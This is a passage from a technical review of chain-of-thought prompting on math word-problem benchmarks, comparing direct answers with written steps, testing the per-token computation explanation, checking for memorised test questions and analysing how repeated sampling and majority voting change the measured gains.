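The steps themselves still matter. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tested all three conditions on one model, LLaDA-8B. This is a diffusion model, unrelated to Llama, that fills in the blanks of a whole reply over many passes and does not have to write from left to right. On 247 GSM8K questions, it scored 45.7% when it had to answer directly, 77.7% when the prompt only described the answer format, and 72.9% when the prompt also asked it to think step by step. With only the format described, 96.4% of its replies contained reasoning anyway. On another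 1,069 questions, asking for step-by-step thinking lowered accuracy by 2.6 points.

Writing out steps raised LLaDA's accuracy by about 30 points, but asking for them had no effect or lowered it slightly. The loss may be peculiar to diffusion models, because the request made LLaDA more likely to settle on its answer before it had filled in the reasoning. The results otherwise match those for Gemma 2 9B, whose accuracy falls by 60 points when it has to answer directly and by half a point when it is asked for steps.

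The two readings are therefore compatible, and the right baseline depends on the question. For deciding whether to add "Let's think step by step" to a prompt, the relevant figure is the gain over free-form answers, which is close to zero for most recent chat models. For deciding whether to demand a bare number, or to cap the length of replies to save money, it is the gain over forced direct answers, which is still around 50 to 65 points for the mid-sized models of 2024.

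Pushkin and colleagues want free-form answers to be the standard baseline for evaluating new methods. Researchers would then not be comparing their methods with a baseline weakened by worked examples, as Mathstral's was. But free-form answers depend on a model's latest training, so a gain measured against them can change between releases even if the written steps help just as much.

In *SwiReasoning* (2025), the open model Qwen3-8B scored 95.7% on GSM8K, writing more than 2,200 tokens per reply. Zhang and colleagues estimated that about 5% of the test's questions are faulty, so GSM8K can no longer be used to distinguish the strongest models of 2026.

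## 2024 to 2026: Why written steps raise accuracy on these problems

Models are much more accurate on these problems when they write out steps than when they are forced to answer directly. The main explanation is that a model does a fixed amount of sequential computation for each token, so it can do more on a harder problem only by writing more tokens. Experiments since 2024 support this fairly well. They also suggest that written steps help mostly with calculating, and much less with working out what to calculate.

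### One trip through the layers per token

These chat models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, and the top layer gives the probabilities for the next token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Qwen2.5 32B has 64. These numbers stay the same however hard the question is. The model goes through the whole stack once for every token it writes.

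Here is an invented problem with four steps:

> A bakery makes 24 trays of 15 rolls. It throws away 40 burnt rolls and packs the rest in bags of 8, which it sells for 3 dollars each. How many dollars does it take in?

If the model has to answer immediately, it must get from the text to 120 in roughly one trip through its layers, working out the 360, the 320 and the 40 internally on the way. If it can write, it needs only one new result per line:

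| What the model writes | What it has to work out | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| 24 × 15 = 360 | One multiplication | The problem |
| 360 − 40 = 320 | One subtraction | The problem and 360 |
| 320 ÷ 8 = 40 | One division | The problem, 360 and 320 |
| 40 × 3 = 120 | One multiplication | The problem and all three results |

Once the model has written an intermediate result, such as 360, it can read the number from the text instead of holding it internally. Writing out the steps also gives the model dozens of passes through its layers, one for each token.

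*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) traces this idea to Nye and colleagues, whose models evaluated polynomials with 20.1% accuracy when they wrote intermediate results on a "scratchpad" and 8.8% when they didn't. The idea would also explain why Cobbe and colleagues' small model did so badly after training on answers alone.

If the explanation is right, the steps have to come before the answer to raise accuracy. Yeom and colleagues tested this on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that can fill in its reply in any order. Two methods that made the reasoning come first raised its step-by-step score from 72.9% to 87.4% with one and 85.4% with the other. The larger gain, 14.5 points, has a 95% interval of about ±7 points.

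### Planning and calculating

Solving a word problem means deciding which calculations to do (planning) and then doing them (execution). A written solution mixes the two, so you can't tell which part the steps improve by comparing replies with and without them. Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution by having models write a plan for each GSM8K problem as a short Python program. For the bakery problem, the program might be `rolls = 24*15 - 40`, `bags = rolls/8`, `answer = bags*3`, which lists every calculation without its result.

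They then finished the job in three ways. The model either stated the answer straight after the program or worked through the program step by step, or a Python interpreter ran it. All the prompts included worked examples. These are the GSM8K scores, in per cent, next to those for ordinary direct answers and ordinary steps:

| Condition | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
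| Direct answer | 12.5 | 20.1 | 39.1 |
| Plan, then direct answer | 10.6 | 19.6 | 42.2 |
| Plan, then written steps | 45.0 | 78.7 | 94.7 |
| Ordinary written steps | 56.2 | 86.4 | 96.1 |
| Plan, then Python | 59.8 | 80.3 | 94.4 |

Having a plan hardly helped the models that then had to answer directly. Llama 3.1 8B's programs gave the right answer 80.3% of the time when Python ran them, but the model got only 19.6% right when it had to state the result itself. It evidently knew what to calculate on most problems and could not do the calculations without writing them down. (The prompts for the Python condition were slightly different, so the programs were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 61 points.)

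The result also counts against the idea that steps help only because a longer reply gives the model more computation. When a model wrote a program before its answer, it produced many extra tokens but no intermediate results, and its accuracy barely changed. Wei and colleagues also found evidence against this idea in 2022, when they had models write a row of dots instead of steps.

Sprague and colleagues conclude that written steps are a poor substitute for an outside solver. On plain GSM8K, their data support this only for Mistral 7B, which scored 3.6 points higher with Python than with written steps, a lead about equal to the margin of error. Mistral might have gained more from Python, but 8.6% of its programs failed to run or give a usable answer. Both Llama models did better with written steps than with Python, by 6.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.7 for the larger one.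 GSM8K's numbers are small, so newer models seldom need help with the arithmetic.

Written steps do little for a model that has chosen the wrong calculations. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) added remarks to GSM8K-style problems that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Llama 3 8B wrote out every step and correctly calculated 88 for Sunday, but then subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190. Such remarks lowered the accuracy of every model in the study, by over 65 percentage points for Phi-3-mini.

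### When the written arithmetic fails

GSM8K-Hard is a version of GSM8K with larger numbers and otherwise the same problems. The solutions therefore need the same steps, and any extra errors should come mainly from the arithmetic. These are Sprague and colleagues' zero-shot scores for the open models:

| Model | Direct answer (%) | With steps (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.8 | 6.7 | +4.9 |
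| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 3.0 | 21.0 | +18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 34.4 | +28.4 |
| Phi-3 Small | 6.9 | 33.0 | +26.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.8 | 40.9 | +32.1 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 5.0 | 48.4 | +43.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0 | 46.6 | +32.6 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 13.7 | 54.8 | +41.1 |

Steps still helped every model, but much less than on plain GSM8K, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.4% with them. Here it got about a third of the questions right. (The scoring rule found no answer in 10.2% of its replies, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.)

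The sequential explanation can account for this too. Multiplying two long numbers is itself a chain of dependent calculations, because each digit of the product depends on carries from the digits to its right. A model that writes the product directly, starting from the left, has to do all the carrying internally. That one line of working then requires more computation than the model can do in a few tokens, as a direct answer does on an ordinary problem.

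The outside solver is much more accurate here. With worked examples in the prompt, switching from ordinary steps to Python raised accuracy from 20.3% to 44.2% for Mistral 7B, from 32.4% to 57.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 47.8% to 68.0% for Llama 3.1 70B.

But arithmetic is only part of the problem. Python does not make mistakes with large numbers, yet the 70-billion-parameter model's score with Python fell from 94.4% on GSM8K to 68.0% on GSM8K-Hard. With ordinary steps, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54 points lower on the harder set, and Python recovered 25.5 of those points, or about half. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) cites a study in which larger numbers often disrupted a model's reasoning even when a tool did the sums. Swapping in large numbers may also make some problems absurd, such as a theatre that sells more seats than it has,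 and a model might then reasonably reconsider its plan.

### Accuracy by number of steps

If a model can chain only a limited number of calculations internally, its direct answers should get worse as problems get longer, while answers with written steps should stay accurate. Kurtulush tested this in 2026 on three chat models, using the first 800 GSM8K test questions, four other benchmarks and greedy decoding. For direct answers, the prompt asked for the answer alone and replies were limited to 32 tokens. Step-by-step replies could run to 2,048 tokens.

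| Model | Layers | Direct answer (%) | With steps (%) | Gain (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 23.1 | 91.1 | +68.0 | ±3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13.8 | 73.6 | +59.9 | ±3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 39.9 | 93.8 | +53.9 | ±3.8 |

(The intervals treat the two runs as independent.)

Kurtulush preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and statistical tests in advance. Kurtulush disclosed in the registration that Qwen2.5 7B's GSM8K scores had already been collected, so that row does not test a true prediction, but nobody had yet broken the scores down by number of steps. Llama's 73.6% with steps is lower than any zero-shot score other teams reported for this model, so its measured gain may be slightly too small.

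The main statistical test was McNemar's, which suits two conditions that share the same questions. It uses only the questions that a model gets right in one condition and wrong in the other, and checks whether they split evenly between the two. For Qwen2.5 7B, questions solved only with steps outnumbered those solved only without them by 544. On GSM8K, the probability of a split this uneven by chance was below $10^{-117}$ for all three models. By contrast, on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen2.5 7B solved 39 questions only with steps and 39 only without.

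With gaps of over 50 points, the test result was never in much doubt. The breakdown by number of steps, which Kurtulush counted from the calculator operations in GSM8K's reference solutions, is more informative. These are the figures for Qwen2.5 32B:

| Steps in the reference solution | Questions | Direct answer (%) | With steps (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2 | 97.9 | +43.7 |
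| 2 to 3 | 444 | 53.8 | 94.8 | +41.0 |
| 4 to 6 | 294 | 18.0 | 91.5 | +73.5 |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1 | 92.9 | +85.8 |

Accuracy without written steps falls from 54% on problems with two or three steps to 18% on those with four to six. With written steps, it drops by only about 3 points over the same range, so the larger fall can't be mainly because longer problems are harder to understand. The last row is weak evidence by itself because it covers only 14 problems, with 1 correct answer without written steps and 13 with them.

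The pattern is similar but smoother on MATH, a set of competition problems. Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy when answering directly falls from 45.5% on the shortest problems to 15.4% on the longest, while its accuracy with written steps stays between 82% and 89%.

Two features of the GSM8K figures fit the explanation less well. Direct accuracy is the same on one-step problems as on those with two or three steps, and a 32-billion-parameter model should do better than 54% on a single calculation. The step count is probably too rough to separate the shortest problems, because one calculator operation can contain several multiplications, such as 20 × 50 × 40. Accuracy with written steps may also vary less with problem length here than it does in general. When Mirzadeh and colleagues added one or two conditions to each problem, accuracy fell for every model they tested, although the models were writing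 out their steps.

A 32-token limit doesn't force the model to answer in a single pass through its layers either, since it allows up to 32 passes and enough room for a line of working. Kurtulush acknowledges this, and that the step-by-step condition uses more computation overall, so the experiment can't show whether the intermediate results or the extra computation made the difference. Sprague and colleagues' plan-then-answer condition is better evidence for that.

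Models with more layers were not always more accurate when answering directly. Qwen2.5 32B has more than twice as many layers as Qwen2.5 7B and scored higher, but Llama 3.1 8B has four more layers than Qwen2.5 7B and scored 9 points lower. A model's training evidently affects how much it can do internally.

### The theorem behind the explanation

The study's hypotheses came from a theorem that Chen, Peng and Wu proved in 2024. It concerns tasks that apply a series of functions, each to the output of the one before. The theorem guarantees that a transformer with $L$ layers will fail on a series of $L$ functions, if it answers without writing intermediate steps, whenever

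$$H \times d \times p \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $n$ is the length of the prompt in tokens. Each layer has $H$ attention heads, the parts that fetch information from other tokens. Each head handles $d$ numbers, and each number is stored in $p$ bits. The left-hand side therefore measures how much information a layer can move to one token.

For Qwen2.5 7B the left-hand side is 28 × 128 × 16 = 57,344. Solving the inequality for $n$ gives

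$$n \ge 57{,}344^{\,2^{112}} \approx 10^{10^{34.4}}$$

so the guarantee starts to apply only when the prompt is that many tokens long. Benchmark prompts have a few hundred to a few thousand. Even with one layer instead of 28, the prompt would need about $10^{76}$ tokens. The theorem also deals with a chain of 28 dependent functions for this model, far longer than any in GSM8K.

The theorem does not show whether a real model can solve a real word problem in one go. The registration presented the hypotheses as predictions of the theorem, but Kurtulush later described the theorem only as a source of inspiration. The evidence for the explanation comes from the experiments, mainly the drop in accuracy on direct answers as the number of steps rises.

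One of Kurtulush's registered predictions was that written steps would lower accuracy on benchmarks that need little sequential work, but on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, they changed it by between 0 and +4.6 points. An early draft reported large losses on these two benchmarks because its scoring rule took the first capital letter from A to D in each reply as the answer.

### Could the models be remembering the answers?

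If the models saw GSM8K's test questions in training, remembered answers would make the gain from written steps look too small, but remembered worked solutions would make it look too large. Researchers can check for this by changing the problems so that the memorised answers are wrong.

Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple built the GSM-Symbolic test set by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates with slots for names and numbers, then filling each template in 50 ways to get 5,000 questions. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored noticeably higher on the original questions than on a typical set of altered ones. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. The researchers suggest that some test questions may have leaked into the training data, and argue that the models copy patterns of reasoning from training instead of reasoning logically.

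Every model in that test wrote out its steps, so the results can't show how the gain changes. Kurtulush filled the gap by running both conditions on 800 GSM-Symbolic questions:

| Model | Direct, GSM8K (%) | Direct, GSM-Symbolic (%) | With steps, GSM8K (%) | With steps, GSM-Symbolic (%) | Gain, GSM8K (points) | Gain, GSM-Symbolic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.1 | 19.2 | 91.1 | 84.6 | +68.0 | +65.4 |
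| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8 | 14.1 | 73.6 | 79.5 | +59.9 | +65.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 39.9 | 30.4 | 93.8 | 90.1 | +53.9 | +59.8 |

All three models still gained about 60 to 65 points, so memorised solutions can't be the main source of the gain. Qwen2.5 32B's direct score fell by 9.5 points, so it may have memorised some answers. In that case, its measured gain on GSM8K was slightly too small.

The comparison is imperfect because the GSM8K scores come from the first 800 test questions and the GSM-Symbolic scores from variations on 100 questions, so the two sets differ in more than names and numbers. That may be why Llama 3.1 8B, when using steps, scored 5.9 points higher on the altered questions than on the originals, which memorisation can't explain. The 800 altered questions are also far from independent, because 50 versions of one template are about equally hard.

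Długosz and colleagues addressed this last problem when they re-ran 20 of the open models that Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested. Their statistical model estimates how hard each template is and tests whether the altered versions are harder than the original. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. Part of the reason is that a score on 100 original questions is imprecise. At 85% accuracy, its 95% confidence interval is about ±7 points, and the drops that Mirzadeh and colleagues charted ranged from 0.3 to 9.2 points.

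They also found that the numbers in GSM-Symbolic are larger than those in GSM8K, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. After adjustment for number size, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight remaining models. The effect of larger numbers disappeared when the models wrote Python code that an interpreter ran, so it appears to come from arithmetic, as on GSM8K-Hard. Larger numbers could also explain some or all of the fall in Qwen2.5 32B's direct score.

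Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation for the drop in accuracy of Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B than patterns learned from training data. Even for these two models, the drop disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt were worded differently. All the models they tested had at most 30 billion parameters and wrote steps or code, so the study provides little evidence about memorised direct answers.

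Learning from similar problems, rather than memorising particular ones, surely matters. The limit on computation per token explains why direct answers fail, but not why Llama 2 7B did so much worse when writing out steps than Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on far more text.

### How much to write

If written steps help by dividing up the work, writing more should stop helping once each step is small enough. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, tested Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K with five prompts that produced increasingly long replies. The prompt for the shortest replies asked for only the important steps, and the prompt for the longest asked the model to explain each step and check it twice. Each prompt included two worked examples in the same style, and the model answered every question five times with random sampling. The error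 rate was lowest at an intermediate reply length.

They caution that this does not prove a best length exists. The longer prompts also asked for checking and explanation, and a model can change a correct answer to a wrong one while checking it.

Their own explanation of why steps help doesn't involve layers at all. They treat an answer as a choice among $N$ possibilities and derive a bound on the error that grows as $N^{2/d}$, where $d$ describes how complex the input is. Splitting one large choice into several small ones replaces a single large term with a sum of small terms. Suppose that $d = 2$ and there are 1,000 possible answers. The bound is then proportional to 1,000 for a direct answer and to $k \times 1{,}000^{1/k}$ for $k$ equal steps:

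| Number of steps | Size of the error bound (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 30 |
| 6 | 19 |
| 30 | 38 |

Adding steps helps at first because the model has fewer options to choose from at each one. Beyond some point, more steps narrow the choice very little, and each still adds a chance of error.

Some of their measurements fit this account. Qwen3-32B was about a tenth as uncertain of the next token on GSM8K's human-written worked solutions as on Wikipedia text. When it had to answer directly, it was about as uncertain as on Wikipedia text. But the sequential explanation also predicts that a model will be unsure of an answer it has not had room to calculate, so these measurements don't distinguish between the two explanations, and both may well be true.

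Models already adjust solution length somewhat without special instructions. In Kurtulush's step-by-step runs on MATH, replies averaged 558 tokens on the shortest problems and 839 on the longest. Asking for more detail may therefore add mostly repetition, at least on problems as short as GSM8K's.

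## 2022 to 2026: Does the gain survive repeated sampling?

Most of the gains so far were measured by asking each question once, usually with greedy decoding. A model that samples its replies can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next, so one reply per question may misstate how much step-by-step prompting helps. Asking many times helps, but the result then depends on whether the researcher averages the accuracy of the replies, takes the most common answer, or counts a question as solved if any reply is right. Worked solutions are also much longer than bare answers, so a fair comparison may need to allow both prompting methods the same number of tokens.

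The average gain appears to hold up under repeated sampling. Majority voting more than tripled it for the base version of Mistral-7B, from 7.6 points to 26.5. The other two comparisons remain largely untested with forced direct answers, so some of the evidence has to be calculated rather than measured.

### Ten replies to one question

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting any question right when it answers directly and a 40% chance when it writes out steps, close to the rates Battle and Gollapudi measured for Mistral-7B. It answers every question ten times each way.

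| How the ten replies count | Direct answer (%) | With steps (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 10.0 | 40.0 | +30.0 |
| Majority vote, wrong answers all different | 30.3 | 95.8 | +65.5 |
| Majority vote, wrong answers all the same | 0.1 | 26.7 | +26.6 |
| Solved if any reply is right | 65.1 | 99.4 | +34.3 |

The average stays at 10% and 40% however many replies the model gives. More replies only make the measurement more precise.

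A majority vote keeps the most frequent final answer. Despite the name, the winner needs only more votes than any other answer, not more than half. If the wrong replies all give different numbers, two correct replies out of ten are enough to win, and with steps the chance of getting at least two is

$$1 - 0.6^{10} - 10 \times 0.4 \times 0.6^{9} = 95.4\%$$

The other 0.4 points come from ties. If all ten answers differ and one is right, a random pick is correct one time in ten. The same calculation for direct answers gives 30.3%, including ties. Voting therefore raises both scores and more than doubles the gain from step-by-step prompting.

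If the wrong replies all give the same number, the correct answer needs six votes, or five and a win in the tie-break. Voting then lowers both scores, because when a model is right 40% of the time, the wrong answer usually gets more votes. So voting helps a model that is right less than half the time only when its wrong answers differ from one another.

Real mistakes fall somewhere in between. In the theatre problem from the start of this report, a model that overlooks "three quarters" will get 40,000 every time. A model that writes steps may well repeat an error too, such as subtracting the five small kiwis. But arithmetic slips at different points in a solution tend to produce different totals, so errors plausibly scatter more when the model writes steps. If instead they scattered only in the direct answers, the vote would give 30.3% without steps and 26.7% with them, and the gain would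 disappear.

The last row uses $1-(1-p)^k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ replies is correct when each is correct with probability $p$. The gain peaks at 52.7 points with four replies, falls to 34.3 with ten, and is about half a point with 50, because by then direct prompting has nearly always produced at least one correct reply. This scoring is generous, since somebody still has to know which reply is right.

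Ten worked solutions take more compute than ten direct answers. If a worked solution takes 300 tokens and a direct answer takes 5, ten worked solutions use as many tokens as 600 direct answers. The average gain stays at 30 points, but 600 direct answers would almost certainly include a correct one, and the correct answer would also win the vote if the wrong answers were all different. The number of direct answers falls to about 40 if the model also has to read a 90-token question for each reply and reading a token takes as much compute as writing one.

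These calculations unrealistically assume that every question is equally hard for the model. Suppose instead that a model answering directly has a 20% chance on half the questions and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 10%, but it now solves only 44.6% of the questions in ten tries instead of 65.1%, and it can't solve more than half however many tries it gets. The difference between questions a model sometimes gets right and questions it never gets right matters for what follows.

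### What more samples can and cannot fix

That difference also determines how precise a measured accuracy is. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of getting question $i$ right. For a test with $n$ questions and $K$ sampled replies to each, Miller splits the variance of the measured accuracy into two parts:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\operatorname{E}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{K}\right]$$

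The first part comes from the choice of questions and the second from the randomness of the replies. Increasing $n$ shrinks both parts, but increasing $K$ shrinks only the second.

Miller works through a case in which the chances spread evenly from 0 to 1. The first part is then 1/12 and the second is 1/6 divided by $K$. These are the resulting standard errors, in percentage points:

| Replies per question | 100 questions | 1,319 questions |
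|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Unlimited | 2.9 | 0.8 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few replies. Going from one reply per question to four halves the variance, and no number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds. Asking 100 questions ten times each therefore gives a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 1.6 for asking 1,000 questions once. A researcher who treated the 1,000 replies to 100 questions as independent would wrongly report 1.6.

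How much of the variance comes from the replies and how much from the choice of questions depends on the model. If it has a 40% chance of solving each question, all the variance comes from the replies, and sampling ten replies to each of 100 questions instead of one cuts the standard error from 4.9 points to 1.5. If it always solves 40 of the questions and never solves the other 60, extra replies leave the standard error at 4.9 points.

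Repeated sampling does not correct for a poor answer-extraction rule, a faulty reference answer or an unlucky choice of prompt, such as one of the weaker of Battle and Gollapudi's 60 system messages.

Greedy decoding removes the randomness in the replies, but Miller advises against using it for that purpose because it can increase the variance due to the choice of questions. On a true/false test where the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, greedy decoding rounds each chance to 0 or 1, which triples this variance from 1/12 to 1/4.

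Miller calculates the smallest true gain that a test would detect 80% of the time. With 198 questions in both conditions, raising the number of replies per question from one to ten lowers this minimum from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller's stated assumptions give 12.9 and 6.8, because the variance of the difference between the two conditions should be 1/12 instead of 1/9. One reply per question is therefore enough to detect a gain of 40 or 50 points over forced direct answers. Repeated sampling is mainly useful for small gains, like those over free-form answers, and for comparing one model's gain with another's.

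### The average over many replies

Step-by-step replies are about as accurate when sampled as when decoded greedily. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, had three Qwen2.5 chat models write one greedy solution and 16 solutions sampled at a temperature of 0.7 for each of 150 GSM8K questions.

| Model | Greedy, with steps (%) | Average sampled reply, with steps (%) | Difference (points) | 95% interval (points) |
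|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72.0 | 70.1 | +1.9 | −3.0 to +6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 83.3 | 84.4 | −1.1 | −4.4 to +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.7 | 90.1 | −1.5 | −4.1 to +1.0 |

The differences are small and go in both directions, so a greedy score is a fair stand-in for the average here. (The last difference is 1.5 and not 1.4 because of rounding.)

Sampling seems to hurt more when the model doesn't write steps. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave the base version of Mistral-7B each GSM8K problem in a plain question-and-answer layout with no request for steps, and it usually answered directly. Greedy decoding scored 9.9%, and a single reply sampled at a temperature of 0.7 scored 7.5%. Drawing each token from the ten most probable scored 4.9%, and drawing from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability scored 6.4%.

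In *GCoT-Decoding*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test and averaged three runs. Mistral-7B scored 10.5% with greedy decoding and 8.4% at a temperature of 0.7, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.9% with greedy decoding and 13.1% at 0.7.

If sampling lowers accuracy by a few points for direct answers and by almost nothing for worked solutions, the gain in average accuracy should be at least as large as the gain under greedy decoding. But this inference combines evidence from chat models that wrote steps with evidence from models that mostly didn't, and none of these studies sampled both a forced direct answer and a worked solution from the same chat model.

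### Where majority voting came from

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency, a majority vote over worked solutions, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They kept the eight worked examples of Wei and colleagues, sampled 40 solutions to each question instead of taking the greedy one, and returned the most frequent final answer. They reasoned that a problem usually has several correct routes to one answer, while mistaken routes are less likely to end at the same wrong number.

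On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, LaMDA 137B from 17.1% to 27.7%, and UL2, the only mid-sized model in the study, from 4.1% to 7.3%. The voting scores are averages over ten runs of 40 samples, with a standard deviation of at most half a point, so randomness in the replies can't explain the improvements.

Weighting the votes was no better than counting them equally. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability the model had given to its solution (adjusted for length), PaLM 540B scored 74.1%. The model gave nearly the same adjusted probability to all its solutions, right or wrong, so the weights made little difference.

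PaLM's score is also well below the 96% that a 40% model reached with ten votes in the arithmetic above. PaLM presumably got some questions wrong on nearly every attempt, and on others it must have repeated the same wrong answer.

As the number of votes grows, accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which the correct answer is the model's most common answer. *Best-of-∞* (2025) uses this limit to define a model's voting performance. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) notes that voting typically fails on problems a model solves less than half the time. The one-half mark is only a rule of thumb, since a 40% chance of a correct answer is enough when the wrong answers are spread widely. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurts small models on most hard science problems.

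Agreement among replies is useful even when it doesn't change the answer. *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning* (2024) found that, for models in the Mistral family, agreement usually predicted whether an answer was right better than other measures of confidence. An answer shared by nine out of ten replies is much more likely to be right than one shared by only three.

### Mistral-7B with and without a request for steps

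Wang and colleagues voted only on worked solutions in their GSM8K tests, so they couldn't tell whether voting widens the gain. Wang and Zhou ran votes both ways on the whole GSM8K test set. These are their results for base Mistral-7B, where the request is a zero-shot step-by-step prompt and every method except greedy decoding uses ten replies:

| Method | No request (%) | With the request (%) | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
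|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9 | 17.5 | +7.6 | 8% |
| Majority vote | 12.9 | 39.4 | +26.5 | 30% |
| First-token branching, most confident reply | 25.1 | 40.2 | +15.1 | 20% |
| First-token branching, combined | 25.3 | 48.4 | +23.1 | 31% |

Voting added 3.0 points to accuracy without the request for steps and 21.9 points with it. The gain from asking for steps grew from 7.6 points (±2.6) with greedy decoding to 26.5 (±3.2) with voting. The margins assume that the runs were independent.

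Wang and Zhou's explanation is that, without a step-by-step prompt, the model is very likely to begin its response with a number. When all the samples begin that way, they contain no working, and choosing the most common answer is unlikely to correct errors. With the prompt, the samples attempt the problem in different ways, and the most common answer is often correct even when the greedy attempt is wrong.

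Voting over repeated samples increases the gain from step-by-step prompting less for a stronger model. With greedy decoding, asking for steps raised the accuracy of PaLM-2 Large, a Google base model, from 34.8% to 75.1%, a gain of 40.3 points. With voting, it raised accuracy from 40.6% to 85.3%, a gain of 44.7 points. The gain grew by only 4.4 points because the greedy worked solutions were already mostly right.

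The two branching rows come from a method that Wang and Zhou invented to find worked solutions without prompting for them. The software continues greedily from each of the ten most probable first tokens, producing ten replies. It then measures the model's confidence in each reply's final answer by taking the difference in probability between the most likely and second most likely token at each position in the answer, and averaging these differences.

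In one of their examples, from PaLM-2 Large, Kylar buys 16 glasses. One glass costs 5 dollars, but every second glass costs 60% of the price, so the correct total is 64 dollars. The greedy reply was "$60.00", with a confidence of 0.029 out of 1. Three of the other replies they show also gave 60, with little or no working. A reply that began "We can calculate the price" worked through the problem to reach 64, with a confidence of 0.994. A majority vote would have chosen 60, but picking the most confident reply gives the right answer.

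Wang and Zhou checked the first 100 GSM8K questions by hand and found that, for 88% of them, the most confident reply contained written steps. On 100 GSM8K questions, PaLM-2 Large scored 44% with greedy decoding and 72% with the most confident of ten branches. Choosing the reply with the highest overall probability gave 37%, because short wrong answers are often more probable than long correct ones.

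The branching has to happen early, because once a reply has started with "5", choosing a different token later rarely corrects it. The "combined" version in the table adds up the confidence of all the replies that share an answer, then keeps the answer with the highest total. This raised the score from 40.2% to 48.4% with the request, the best result Wang and Zhou got from this model, but made almost no difference without it.

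Branching without a step-by-step request scored 25.1%, while greedy decoding with the request scored 17.5%. Base Mistral-7B could evidently write useful steps, but rarely began that way without being asked.

Wang and Zhou also tried branching on the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, again without asking for steps, and raised its score from 31.2% to 38.2%. This compares branching with greedy decoding, so it does not show how voting affects a chat model. The 7.0-point gain is less than half the base model's 15.2 points, probably because instruction training had already taught the model to begin many replies with working. The 31.2% is close to the 34.3% that Khan and colleagues got from Mistral 7B with a plain prompt. Wang and Zhou found that the tuned model still sometimes tried to answer directly, and branching helps in those cases.

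Luo and colleagues confirmed that voting does little for Mistral-7B without a request for steps. Voting over ten samples scored 16.3%, and first-token branching scored 21.9%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same methods scored 28.5% and 36.3%, against 17.9% with greedy decoding. They did not combine either method with a request for steps on GSM8K, so their results can't show whether voting widens the gain from step-by-step prompting for Llama 3.1 8B.

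### Voting with Llama 2 chat

The closest test on a mid-sized chat model comes from Tencent. In *More Agents Is All You Need*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled 40 replies per GSM8K question from two Llama 2 chat models, with and without asking for steps, and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Model | Replies | No request (%) | "Let's think step by step" (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
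| Llama-2-13B-chat | One | 35 | 40 | +5 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | Vote of 40 | 59 | 61 | +2 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | One | 54 | 57 | +3 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | Vote of 40 | 74 | 73 | −1 |

Voting raised accuracy by 16 to 24 points in every row, and with 40 votes the 13-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter model did with a single reply. But with voting, asking for steps added almost no further gain.

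This result doesn't necessarily contradict the Mistral one, because the baselines differ. Li and colleagues let the models answer in any form. Llama-2-13B-chat must have written steps in most replies without being asked, because it can't get 35% of GSM8K right by answering directly (other studies put its direct-answer accuracy at 5% to 8%). GPT-3.5, which they also tested, averaged 235 tokens per reply without the request for steps and 228 with it. Voting therefore used mostly worked solutions in both conditions, so the level scores are unsurprising.

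The table's small gains of 3 or 5 points could easily be chance, because Li and colleagues report a standard error of about 3 points for the single-reply scores. By Miller's formula, an error that large at 35% accuracy implies that the test had at most a few hundred questions.

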